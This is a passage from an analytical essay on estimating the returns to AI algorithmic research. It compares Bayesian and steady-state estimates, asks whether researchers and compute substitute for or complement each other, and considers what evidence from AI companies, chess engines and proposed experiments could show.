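A single measurement of progress thus narrows the range of r for vision from three orders of magnitude to a factor of about three. In both fields, the probability that r exceeds 1 is at least 75 percent under the model. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, nevertheless calls the evidence for this statistically insignificant. It gives more weight to the chess engine Stockfish, where the data are much better and the estimate is below 1.

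The medians are very close to the results of simple division, but this is weaker support than it looks because the Bayesian estimates also assume a steady state, in a softer form. Erdil and colleagues had to choose a typical growth rate for A at the start of the period, and they chose the steady-state rate because they wanted a prior in which inputs and efficiency usually grow exponentially together. They acknowledge that this choice has a large influence when there is only one data point. If measured progress is much slower than the prior predicts, the method tends to attribute part of the shortfall to a low r.

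The prior matters more when the data are weaker. For linear programming software, whose efficiency rose only ninefold in twenty years, the Bayesian median is 1.08, compared with 1.51 by simple division.

### How certain are the intervals?

The 90 percent range for vision is too narrow, because the calculation treats the nine-month doubling time as exact. The study behind this figure gave a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. With the same growth in authors, a doubling time of 4 months gives an r of 3.3, and one of 25 months gives 0.52. The older estimate of 16 months, from retraining networks to AlexNet's accuracy, gives 0.82. So measurement error in A alone produces a wider range than the published one.

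The 11-month figure for reinforcement learning measures efficiency by how much practice a program needs to reach a given score on Atari video games, not by how much training compute it needs. A program that learns from half as many games but does four times as much calculation on each one has improved by this measure, even though its training uses twice as much compute. The resulting r is therefore not a return for A as defined here.

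The rate also varies with the score that the program has to reach. For Atari, Forethought reports doubling times from 10 to 18 months. Dividing these rates of progress by the growth in authors that the 1.66 implies gives values of r from 1.8 down to 1.0. OpenAI's rough figures for training compute show much faster progress, with efficiency doubling every four months for the board game Go, which would put r at 4.6. But those figures cover a short period, and a few projects at one or two companies may not represent the whole field. Any single estimate of r for reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence.

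### The implausible exponents

The median λ is 1.48 for reinforcement learning and 1.41 for vision. Both are above 1, a range that Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic.

The prior explains much of this. It gives λ an even chance of exceeding 1, and the data then favour a λ larger than β. The method doesn't rule out high values, and the 90 percent ranges extend from far below 1 to far above it, so the medians are little evidence that λ is above 1.

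The return to research, r, is less affected. Someone who rejects the estimated λ can still accept the estimated r of 1.44, because a λ of 1 with a β of 0.70 gives the same value, as does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.35. But a lower λ slows the approach to the steady state, so the result depends more on how fast efficiency was growing at the start.

### What author counts leave out

A more serious objection is that author counts, like paper counts, don't measure experiment compute. Erdil and colleagues give this as an example of a missing input. Leaving compute out is the same as setting s to 0, which attributes all progress from larger experiments to researchers.

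A rough correction is possible. Suppose that experiment compute in vision grew about as fast as the training compute of notable AI models, which was about 4.1 times a year, or a rate of 1.41. With an s of 0.67, research effort then grew at

0.33 × 0.64 + 0.67 × 1.41 = 1.16

and r is 0.92/1.16, or 0.80. With an s of 0.4, it is 0.97. Compute at universities, where much of vision research took place, probably grew more slowly than this, and with slower growth r would be higher. Still, the correction brings vision down to roughly the value for language models in company data. The apparent difference between an r of 1.4 for vision and 0.96 for language may have more to do with what the researchers counted than with the two fields.

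Ho and Whitfill's 2025 update has the same limitation. It uses the Bayesian method on their paper counts, again with deliberately vague priors. For language, they count papers that OpenAlex labels as both natural language processing and deep learning.

The central estimates of r are above 1 for vision and reinforcement learning, and higher still for language. The credible intervals are wide and overlap, so the ranking of the fields means little. The language estimates can be compared with the company data for the same technology. The rate of progress is about the same in both calculations, so almost all of the disagreement must come from the denominator, the growth rate of research input. For simple division to give an r above 1, papers on language modelling must have grown at less than about 1.0 to 1.1 a year, whereas research effort at OpenAI grew at 1.15.

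Neither series measures all the work that went into language models. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, a narrow measure of effort often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. A company that goes from 10 to 1,000 researchers has grown a hundredfold, even if most of the newcomers had been working on similar problems at universities. The right measure depends on how much those people were already contributing to the company's algorithms, and Erdil and colleagues offer no general way to determine this. In principle, one could pick the measure that best explains how the rate of progress changed over time, but for AI we have only an average rate.

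### Which input moves r most?

The growth rate of efficiency is the numerator of r, so a 10 percent error in it changes r by 10 percent. An error in the growth rate of one research input has less effect, because that input makes up only part of the denominator. In Ho and Whitfill's fit, a 10 percent increase in the growth rate of compute lowers r by about 7 percent, while the same increase for labour lowers r by about 2 percent. Increasing s by 10 percent lowers r by 2 to 3 percent.

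Some inputs are also more uncertain than others. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at Ho and Whitfill's values, where r is 0.96. The ranges come from published measurements, except the range for s, which comes from different ways of reading OpenAI's 2024 budget.

| Input | Range | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency, pretraining | 1.5× to 64× a year | 0.35–3.61 |
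| Growth of software efficiency, all training | 2× to 50× a year | 0.60–3.40 |
| Growth of research labour | 1.6× to 3× a year | 1.07–0.89 |
| Growth of experiment compute | 3× to 4.9× a year | 1.08–0.81 |
| Compute share | 0.36 to 0.87 | 1.09–0.89 |

The rate of algorithmic progress affects r the most. Varying it across its range changes r by a factor of ten in the first row and nearly six in the second, whereas varying any one of the three inputs to research changes r by no more than about a third. Even with all three inputs set to raise or lower r as much as possible, r stays between 0.72 and 1.58. Better data on staff and computing budgets would therefore improve the estimate of r much less than the figures on training compute since 2024 that Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish.

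The table leaves out the choice of whose research to count. In the earlier illustration, adding universities cut the average growth of research effort from 1.15 to 0.68 a year. That change alone raises r from 0.96 to 1.62, which is a larger effect than varying any of the three research inputs within its published range. This uncertainty is hard to reduce by measurement because it concerns how useful outside research is to the leading companies.

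### What the record excludes

If efficiency triples each year and inputs grow at the rates from company data, an r of 2 is too high for any compute share s. Even with s at 0, efficiency would grow 5.5-fold a year. An r of 0.5 is too low, because efficiency would grow at most 1.9-fold a year, with s at 1. An r below 1 is possible only if s is above about one half.

If efficiency rises tenfold a year, none of the pairs that fit the tripling are correct. An r of 1 would predict growth of at most 3.7 times a year. The smallest r that fits is 1.77, and it requires progress to depend on compute alone. The tenfold estimate is therefore inconsistent with an r of about 1, unless research effort has grown much faster than in the company data or efficiency growth is temporarily above its steady rate, for example because of a burst of progress from reasoning models.

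Computer chips have an r of nearly 5. If AI algorithms had the same r, growth in research effort would have raised software efficiency at least about 70-fold a year, which is slightly above the top of the interval for pretraining. The r for AI algorithms has therefore almost certainly been lower than for chips, at least if research effort grew as fast as it did in the leading companies.

At the low end, Erdil and colleagues put r for the American economy at about 0.25, and Bloom and colleagues' original study put it at 0.32. With r at 0.32 and compute shares above one half, software efficiency would have grown by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 a year. This is far slower than the usual estimates, but it fits rather well if most of the measured progress came from larger training runs that made better use of the transformer. In that case, research effort accounts for a growth rate of only 0.3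 to 0.4, and r is between 0.26 and 0.35. The low values are therefore harder to rule out than they would be based on any one study's interval.

The record rules out Romer's β of 0 unless λ is also close to zero. With a λ of 1 and Ho and Whitfill's inputs, β must lie between 0.28 and 2.8 to match steady growth of 1.5 to 64 times a year. With a λ of 0.1, β must lie between 0.03 and 0.28, and any departure from the steady rate would take about six years to halve. Efficiency could therefore grow at a nearly constant rate over the short record of large language models while still far from the steady state that the calculation of r assumes.

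## What if researchers and compute replace each other poorly?

The fits above all use the Cobb-Douglas formula for research effort, R = L^(1−s) · E^s, which keeps the compute share s constant however many chips each researcher has. That assumption must fail at some point, because a person can plan and interpret only so many experiments in a week. Compute has also been growing faster than labour, at 1.30 a year compared with 0.85, so compute per researcher rises by 57 percent a year, or about 90-fold in a decade.

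*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) makes the same assumption in its model of research that combines scientists and computers. In the model, compute grows faster than the number of scientists. If compute were a poorer replacement for scientists than the model assumes, it might be best to invest more in scientists.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily a company can swap researchers for compute, or compute for researchers. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ percent more compute per researcher. If σ is 0, research needs a fixed number of chips per person, so the company keeps the same ratio. If σ is very large, the two inputs are almost interchangeable, and the company moves nearly all its spending to the cheaper one. Economists call the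 inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1.

The constant-elasticity form, usually shortened to CES, allows any value of σ:

R = [(1−a) · L^((σ−1)/σ) + a · E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L and E are multiples of their starting levels, so both begin at 1, and a is the initial compute share. The exponents are undefined at σ = 1, but the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas as σ nears 1.

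With σ at 0.5, it simplifies to

R = 1 / [(1−a)/L + a/E]

If a is 2/3 and compute stays at its starting level, an unlimited number of researchers raises research effort by only 50%. Unlimited compute with the original staff triples it. Research effort has such ceilings whenever σ is below 1, but not in the Cobb-Douglas case.

### Long-run rates when one input grows faster

In the CES form, the compute share depends on how much compute each researcher has:

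s/(1−s) = a/(1−a) · (E/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Research effort still grows at (1−s) · g_L + s · g_E at any moment, but s now changes over time. Suppose compute grows faster than labour, so E/L keeps rising. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and s falls towards zero, which leaves labour to set the growth rate. If σ is above 1, s rises towards 1 and compute sets it. The same reasoning holds with the inputs reversed, so software efficiency eventually grows at

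g_A = r · min(g_L, g_E) if the inputs are complements

g_A = r · max(g_L, g_E) if they are substitutes

Ho and Whitfill describe one case of the first result, in which research needs both labour and compute, and compute grows slowly. Research effort then ends up proportional to compute, however fast labour grows.

With r at 0.955, A would eventually grow 2.3-fold a year if the inputs are complements and 3.5-fold if they are substitutes, compared with threefold under Cobb-Douglas.

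### How quickly the compute share changes

The next table starts from a compute share of 2/3 and uses the same input growth, 0.85 for labour and 1.30 for compute.

| Years | Compute per researcher | s if σ = 0.5 | g_R if σ = 0.5 | s if σ = 2 | g_R if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.6× | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 3.9× | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
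| 5 | 9.5× | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 90× | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.28 |

With σ at 0.5, compute per researcher is up about 9.5-fold after five years, s has fallen to 0.17, and research effort is growing at 0.93 a year instead of 1.15. The growth rate that A is approaching has fallen from 1.10 to 0.89, which means multiplying by 2.4 each year instead of 3. Research effort has risen 174-fold over the five years, compared with 314-fold under Cobb-Douglas.

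People who worry about bottlenecks in AI research usually have compute in mind. But when compute grows faster than staff, as it has at OpenAI on these figures, poor substitution makes labour the scarce input. In the example, a company that doubled its experiment compute in year five would raise research effort by only about 10 percent, while doubling its staff would raise it by 70 percent. (If AI systems start to do much of the research, labour may become the faster-growing input, and compute the scarce one.)

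The change is gradual unless σ is very low, and it depends on the gap between the two growth rates. If staff tripled and compute grew 3.3-fold each year, s would still be about 0.56 after five years, even with σ at 0.5.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and reports that other models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 to 0.67. At 0.61, research effort in the example would grow at 0.99 after five years. However, these values draw largely on studies of workers and machinery in the wider economy, and the compute in Tadepalli's model runs AI researchers rather than experiments.

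All of these effects are small compared with the uncertainty in g_A. Measurements of algorithmic progress range from 1.5× to 64× a year, so we can't estimate σ by checking whether progress has slowed from 3× to 2.4×. The obvious other source of evidence on σ is what companies buy.

### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from their data on staff, pay and compute at four AI companies. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, with w the yearly cost of an employee and p the price of computation, the CES form implies

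ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + a constant

σ is the slope of a line that relates compute per employee to the relative price of labour. Fitting this line with a separate constant for each company gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute halves.

Their second model starts from the idea that a bigger training run needs bigger experiments. An experiment that was informative for GPT-2 may reveal little about a model trained with thousands of times more compute. They therefore replaced experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, x · E/T, where T is the compute for training the company's own models. The constant x allows for small experiments that predict the results of large ones. If a run at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't raise this number, since they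 stretch the compute for experiments and for final runs equally. The equation becomes

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln T + a constant

With training compute included, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra near-frontier experiments.

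Both results come from the same history, in which companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. The first model uses the price of computation, which became much cheaper relative to pay. When people spend a growing share on something that is getting cheaper, they are usually using it in place of something else, so this model implies that researchers and compute are substitutes. The second model uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to pay because training runs grew faster than the price of computation fell. People who spend a growing share on something that is getting more expensive probably cannot do without it, so this model implies that researchers and compute are complements.

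Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with several changes. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | σ with total compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
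| Pay predicted from local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row uses general wages in the area because whatever made AI companies use more compute per person may also have pushed up their researchers' pay. It should have less effect on general wages.

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is fair for the right-hand column. In the middle column, however, calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1 between substitutes and complements, and the estimate from 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1. The case that raw compute and labour are substitutes is therefore weaker than the headline figure suggests.

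### How far to trust the two estimates

The biggest weakness is Whitfill and Wu's assumption that experiment compute is always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level throughout, apart from the constant x, even though the model is meant to measure how companies trade experiments against staff. They acknowledge that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which makes the equation's fit (it explains 98 percent of the variation) less impressive than it looks.

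The first model has better data than the second but fails a simple check. If total compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should leave σ roughly unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to almost zero. This does not show that the second model is right, because a flawed measure of experiment compute could produce the same drop.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. The choice between the two models depends on whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute, which they consider unclear.

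### Would progress already have stalled?

Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) set off a debate about how low σ could plausibly be. Epoch AI had cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated a σ of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson doubts that this estimate applies to researchers and compute. Such studies usually cover about a twofold difference in the ratio of labour to capital, and most measure effects over only a year or so. Over longer periods, companies can reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. Jones uses this to explain why Cobb-Douglas fits long-run growth well.

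Davidson also thinks the implied ceilings on the speed of progress are too low. With equal weights on labour and compute, a σ of about 0.7 means that adding researchers could never speed up progress more than sixfold at today's compute. He finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible, because researchers with time to spare could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. A tenfold ceiling corresponds to a σ of about 0.77 with his equal weights, and about 0.85 with a compute share of 2/3.

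A commenter on the post raised a more direct historical objection. In the 13 years after AlexNet, by the commenter's estimate, experiment compute grew by about eight orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by three or four. If the two inputs were strong complements, one of them should have become almost worthless over that period. If compute per researcher rose ten-thousandfold, the smaller increase these estimates allow, and the compute share is 0.67 today, then a σ of 0.5 implies a compute share of 0.99995 in 2012. Doubling the number of researchers then would have made no noticeable difference. A σ of 0.83 implies a 2012 share of 0.93, which is much easier to believe. The objection therefore counts against strong complementarity but is consistent with a σ slightly below 1.

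Another commenter replied that compute had also become far cheaper relative to pay, so companies would have bought more of it per researcher unless the two were perfect complements. That is correct, and it is why input ratios need to be compared with prices. But cheaper compute doesn't make a σ of 0.5 plausible, because at that value a ten-thousandfold rise in compute per researcher would require compute to become 100 million times cheaper relative to pay. If the price of compute relative to pay fell by a quarter each year, compute would become only about 40 times cheaper over 13 years.

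Davidson accepts the objection to the simple model but thinks it is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. He counts an experiment as near-frontier if it uses 1 percent of the compute of the largest training run. The number a company can run has changed little over the decade, or perhaps fallen slightly, because training runs grew along with total compute. He guesses that labour grew about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. With a σ of about 0.7, a compute share of 0.67 today would then imply a share of 0.44 ten years ago. Experiments would have become scarcer without stopping research, and companies would have had good reason to keep raising their compute budgets even as chips got cheaper.

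Davidson raised a problem with this version in the original post. If near-frontier experiments were essential and their number fell, progress should have slowed, and there is no clear sign that it did. Suppose experiment compute grows at 1.30 a year and training compute at 1.41, the rate for notable models. The number of near-frontier experiments then shrinks by about 10 percent a year. If σ is close to zero and experiments are the scarce input, research effort shrinks with them, and the steady-state formula implies that growth in A should fade. Even if the number of experiments stayed constant, research effort would also be constant, and A could triple every year only if β were zero, as in Romer's model.

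There are several ways to reconcile strong complementarity with steady progress. A commenter suggested that individual companies may have kept up their experiments even if the industry did not. A company whose spending per model rises from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the final run, for half the cost of that run. But this explains a constant number of experiments, and steady progress under strong complementarity requires a growing number. Researchers may also have become better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, which would raise x.

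Alternatively, research may have produced less of the measured progress than it seems, if most of the gains came from using the transformer in ever larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer clearly beat the LSTM in very small runs, so a small experiment could have identified the better architecture, even if it greatly understated the eventual gain. Small experiments would not reveal the benefit of inventions that help only in large runs.

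A commenter in the same discussion imagines a company with OpenAI's computers whose employees think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter expects this company to progress perhaps ten times more slowly, and sees no reason why the benefit of better staff should stop at exactly OpenAI's present level. Under strong complementarity, the slow company would also gain nothing from more chips. Davidson finds that hard to accept, because the company could still use them to run automated searches over network designs. He calls this probably the best argument against the near-frontier version.

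On balance, a σ somewhat below 1 fits the arguments better than either extreme estimate. Companies compete hard for researchers, and their researchers ask for more compute, so neither input looks close to worthless today.

### Measuring substitution directly

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. This would avoid guessing at past budgets but would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still for managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

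The answer for doubling both inputs would measure λ, because that doubles research effort at any σ. The other two answers would be little help in estimating σ. With a compute share of 2/3, doubling the staff multiplies research effort by 1.26 under Cobb-Douglas and by 1.20 with σ at 0.5, and no manager can estimate progress that precisely. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies research effort by 4.6 and 2.5 respectively, so a survey would need to ask about changes of at least that size.

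## Has the steady-state relation been tested or only assumed?

For AI algorithms, researchers have mostly assumed the steady-state relation g_A = r · g_R rather than tested it. They suppose that growth has reached a steady state and choose r to make the relation fit the historical data, so the fit is not evidence for the relation.

This procedure can fit any two positive growth rates. If someone replaced research effort with an unrelated quantity that grew at 0.50 a year, r would be 1.10/0.50, or 2.2, and the formula would fit the history of AI just as well.

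The Bayesian estimates for vision and reinforcement learning add margins of error, but each uses a single average growth rate. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data to check how well a model fits, and that the estimates are of little use if the model is wrong. For language models, even steady progress is partly assumed, because the usual studies fit a constant rate. Agreement between different growth models is weak evidence, because they share their data. Tadepalli, for example, builds a model that separates AI systems' capability from their efficiency, but takes the efficiency figures largely from the same few studies.

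Erdil and colleagues propose that before relying on a measure of research effort, we should at least be able to reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, meaning that effort has no effect on progress. Jones's evidence against Romer doesn't let us reject it. The number of researchers rose several-fold while the growth rate stayed flat, which contradicts Romer's rule, but growth would also have stayed flat if the number of researchers made no difference. In Jones's law, growth stays constant because rising effort offsets rising difficulty. A law with neither effect fits constant growth equally well and has fewer parameters.

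### The American economy and a chess engine

Two records are long enough to apply the standard to. The first covers the American economy from 1948 to 2014. Here A is productivity (the Solow residual), and research effort is spending on intellectual property divided by the earnings of graduates. Productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and effort by 5.15 percent, so simple division gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues get 0.32 by assuming that λ is 1, and Erdil and colleagues get 0.25 by estimating both exponents.

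The three methods agree reasonably well on r, but the data barely show that research effort matters. Erdil and colleagues compared their fit with one in which λ is zero, meaning that effort has no effect. If that were true, an improvement in fit as large as theirs would still occur by chance about one time in eight. When they refitted the model to 100 random resamplings of the data, λ came out negative in six. Effort may still matter, but the two series are too closely correlated to show whether one drives the other.

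The second record, for the chess engine Stockfish, provides better evidence. It contains 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of developers' tests. The fitted r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If testing had no effect, a fit this much better than the λ = 0 version would occur by chance about once in 250 times.

Erdil and colleagues also fitted both versions to the first 80 percent of the measurements and used them to predict the rest. The later measurements were about 16 times as probable under the version in which testing matters, which they call a slight advantage. They chose the 80 percent split so that the large jump in 2020 fell in the earlier part, because otherwise the comparison would have depended mainly on which version allowed for big jumps.

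A remaining problem is that developers may test more when progress looks likely. The standard remedy is to find a variable that affects progress only by changing the amount of testing. Erdil and colleagues looked for one and found none they trusted.

The Stockfish data therefore give some support to the law of motion, but not to the steady-state formula, because simple division gives about three times the fitted r. Simple division works well in the American data. With the fitted λ of 1.33 and effort growing at about 5 percent a year, deviations from the steady rate halve every ten years, so 66 years is long enough for growth to settle. But the effect of effort is hard to detect in the American data, so they don't support the law of motion.

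It is also unclear how well either value of r applies to AI. Stockfish's A measures how efficiently the program runs, whereas the A in this model measures training efficiency. The number of tests is closer to a measure of experiment compute than of research labour, so using it as the research input amounts to setting s to 1. Chess has a single, precise measure of success, and developers can test a change on the full program. An AI company can rarely afford an experiment as large as its final training run. Epoch AI gives the chess data more weight because of their quality, but that quality doesn't reduce these differences between chess programming and AI research.

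The American estimate is even harder to apply because it averages over many industries and its research input grew less than a twentieth as fast as research effort at AI companies. Ho and Whitfill similarly object that economists designed the law itself for inputs that grow by a few percent a year.

Estimates of r differ across kinds of software, which makes it harder to justify borrowing one for AI. For SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true, Erdil and colleagues get a median of 3.5 and a 90 percent range of 1.3 to 6.9. That doesn't overlap with the 90 percent range for Stockfish, which is about 0.6 to 1.1. The SAT estimate is rough because its rate of progress comes from Moore's law and a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. These differences don't contradict the law, which allows each technology its own r. A stricter test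 would be whether one r fits the same technology in two periods with different input growth.

### Labour and compute grew together

Even if we accept that research effort drives AI progress, we cannot determine from the historical record how much of that progress is due to compute, because many pairs of s and r fit the record equally well. More years of data would not help if labour and compute each kept growing at a constant rate, because changing s would then only multiply the growth rate of research effort by a constant, which a different r would cancel in every year.

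The effects of staff and compute can be separated only by using departures from their shared trend, and these departures are small. If the logarithms of a company's staff and compute had a correlation of 0.98 over eight annual observations, those observations would carry about as much information as a third of one uncorrelated observation, by Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb for correlated variables.

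The best data on AI companies also rest partly on assumptions. Whitfill and Wu fixed the ratio of research compute to training compute, and assumed that a company that released no major model in a given year used as much training compute as the year before. Some of the year-to-year variation that could separate the effect of labour from that of compute therefore comes from these assumptions.

Using older data has not solved the problem. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compare decades of American data on computing power and computing staff with AI papers, patents and benchmark results. They set the compute exponent to 0.20 rather than estimating it from these trends, because about 80 percent of the value added by research and development organisations goes to payroll. That exponent helps explain why papers and patents double only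 about every ten years while computing power doubles every two. They also warn that several decades of annual data are a small sample when each year closely resembles the last.

Their 0.20 is far below the 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI. Both numbers come from the cost shares of different organisations in different periods, so neither is a test of how much compute contributed to AI progress.

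### Other explanations for steady progress

Douglas and Verstyuk's model is an alternative to Jones's law. The current *level* of output depends on the current levels of compute and labour, multiplied by a productivity term that fluctuates around a constant average. If both inputs stopped growing, benchmark results would stop improving at once, whereas under Jones's law a constant research effort would keep improving A, though more and more slowly.

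Douglas and Verstyuk's model fits most of its series fairly well, but almost any model that relates one smooth upward trend to another would do the same. It underpredicts recent benchmark results, which double every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that this is because AI's share of all computing has risen, and point out that Nvidia's revenue grew from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. This explanation is plausible, but it also shows how easily a model can be made to fit by revising its input series.

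Another explanation is that progress depends on the size of the largest computers. Davidson suggests that researchers may have been picking the easy improvements that became available at each new scale of hardware. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. On this view, progress would slow once the largest computers stopped growing, even if companies kept hiring and running more experiments. The steady-state formula predicts no such slowdown, because it doesn't include the size of the largest training run.

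Larger training runs can also raise measured efficiency without any new discoveries, because the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the run. Measured efficiency would then rise at the frontier but much less in small runs, however fast research effort grew. Ho observed that capabilities improved for a year without much growth in training compute. This is only weak evidence against the strongest versions of both scale explanations, because figures for post-training compute are mostly unpublished.

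Progress may also have come from a few big breakthroughs. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the frontier gain to two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. If such breakthroughs arrive at random, progress should come in jumps separated by slow periods, and the average rate over one decade may be a poor predictor of the rate over the next.

Breakthroughs are compatible with Jones's law if more effort makes them more frequent. Erdil and colleagues allow for jumps in their model of Stockfish, although jumps as large as the one in 2020 are uncommon in its simulations. In AI, there have been too few big breakthroughs to tell whether they have become more frequent as effort has grown. Two in eleven years could reflect a true rate anywhere from one every 45 years to two every three years.

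Finally, progress may drive research effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies depend largely on outside investment rather than revenue, and investors presumably invest more when recent progress impresses them. Suppose their funding raises research effort by 1.05 percent for every 1 percent rise in A. Dividing the growth rate of A by that of research effort would then give an r of 0.95 even if the extra effort produced no progress. If this were the whole explanation, budgets would rise after progress sped up, and cutting a budget for unrelated reasons would not slow progress. Effort and progress probably affect each other, so r would be too high or too low by an unknown amount.

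### Has faster input growth sped up progress?

The most direct test is whether efficiency growth changes after input growth does. Research effort may have started to grow faster since 2024, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's research costs have recently grown at a rate of 1.6 a year, while OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 shows no speed-up.

AI assistance may have added to the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. They also cite a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff, but consider it very likely too high. If labour's exponent is 0.33, even a fourfold gain in the productivity of all research labour raises research effort by only 58 percent. Spread over two years, that adds 0.23 to the annual growth rate of research effort.

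If research effort grew at 1.15 a year until late 2024 and has grown at 1.60 since, then with r at 0.955 the steady rate rises from 1.10 to 1.53, or from 3-fold to 4.6-fold a year. The table shows what should have happened by late 2026, two years after the change. The last column shows how far efficiency should be ahead of its old trend.

| Effort exponent | g_A after two years | Yearly factor | Lead over the old trend |
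|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1.50 | 4.5× | 6 months |
| λ = 0.39, as for Stockfish | 1.37 | 4.0× | 3.4 months |
| λ = 0.25 | 1.30 | 3.7× | 2.4 months |
| Effort has no effect | 1.10 | 3.0× | None |

Current measurements are far too imprecise to tell these rows apart. Distinguishing a growth rate of 1.10 from one of 1.30 to 1.50 would require a standard error of about 0.1 to 0.2, but Ho's 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year corresponds to a standard error of about 1.3. If his central guess of 10-fold a year is right, progress has sped up by much more than the formula predicts. With r at 0.955, research effort would have to grow 11-fold a year to sustain 10-fold progress.

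A slowdown in compute growth would be a better test because the predicted effect is larger. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth would slow the growth of METR's task lengths by about 45 percent, or by 50 percent if labour plays no role in research. Training runs would also grow more slowly, so the growth of task lengths would fall by about a quarter even if research effort had no effect on algorithms and they kept improving at their old rate. A doubling time of seven months would then lengthen to about nine months, compared with nearly thirteen under the 45 percent estimate.

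The test would be more informative if the slowdown in compute had nothing to do with how promising the research looked. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If such cancellations reduced one company's experiment compute but not its rivals', researchers could compare the companies' progress. They would have to allow for companies shifting chips between running experiments and serving customers, which could hide much of the effect.

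### Experiments and better records

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute. With random assignment, a project's promise would not affect how much compute it got. Comparing teams with more staff to teams with more compute would give estimates of both s and λ.

An experiment that doubled compute for one group of teams but not another might need a lot of teams. With s at 0.67, doubling a team's compute raises its discoveries by 59 percent if λ is 1, but by only 20 percent if λ is 0.39. If the standard deviation within each group equals its average, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would require about 80 teams per group in the first case and almost 500 in the second. Replacing human labour with AI labour, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, would make such numbers more realistic.

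The experiment would still not measure r, because r also depends on β. Estimating β requires differences in A, but all the teams would start with the same algorithms. Starting some teams with 2020 algorithms would vary A, but the researchers would already know many of the improvements that followed.

Ho and Whitfill also want experiments on whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones, and on how much progress comes from better data. The first would test the explanations based on scale, but only a few organisations can afford a frontier-scale run. The second would show whether the law leaves out a major input. They also suggest checking, without an experiment, whether most advances come from the companies with the most compute or from the same few researchers each time. If the same few researchers are responsible, headcount would be a poor measure of research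 labour.

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for better records of staff numbers by seniority and role, spending on experiment compute by research area and year, and total research spending with a matching price index. They also want efficiency measured at several training scales, which would help separate new discoveries from the benefits of larger runs.

Annual figures would accumulate slowly, and even the 255 efficiency measurements for Stockfish give only modest evidence that testing matters. A company could collect as many in about five years by training a small reference model to a fixed score every week with its latest methods, although these would measure progress only at that model's scale.

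A public effort to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible might provide something similar sooner. Contributors interviewed for a METR study estimated that each 1 percent gain in speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. If λ is 1 and r is 0.955, that cost should slightly more than double each time training becomes twice as fast. Researchers could test this with a record of the hours spent on each successive improvement, but not with an average cost.

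## What rate does the model predict if compute slows or AI does the research?

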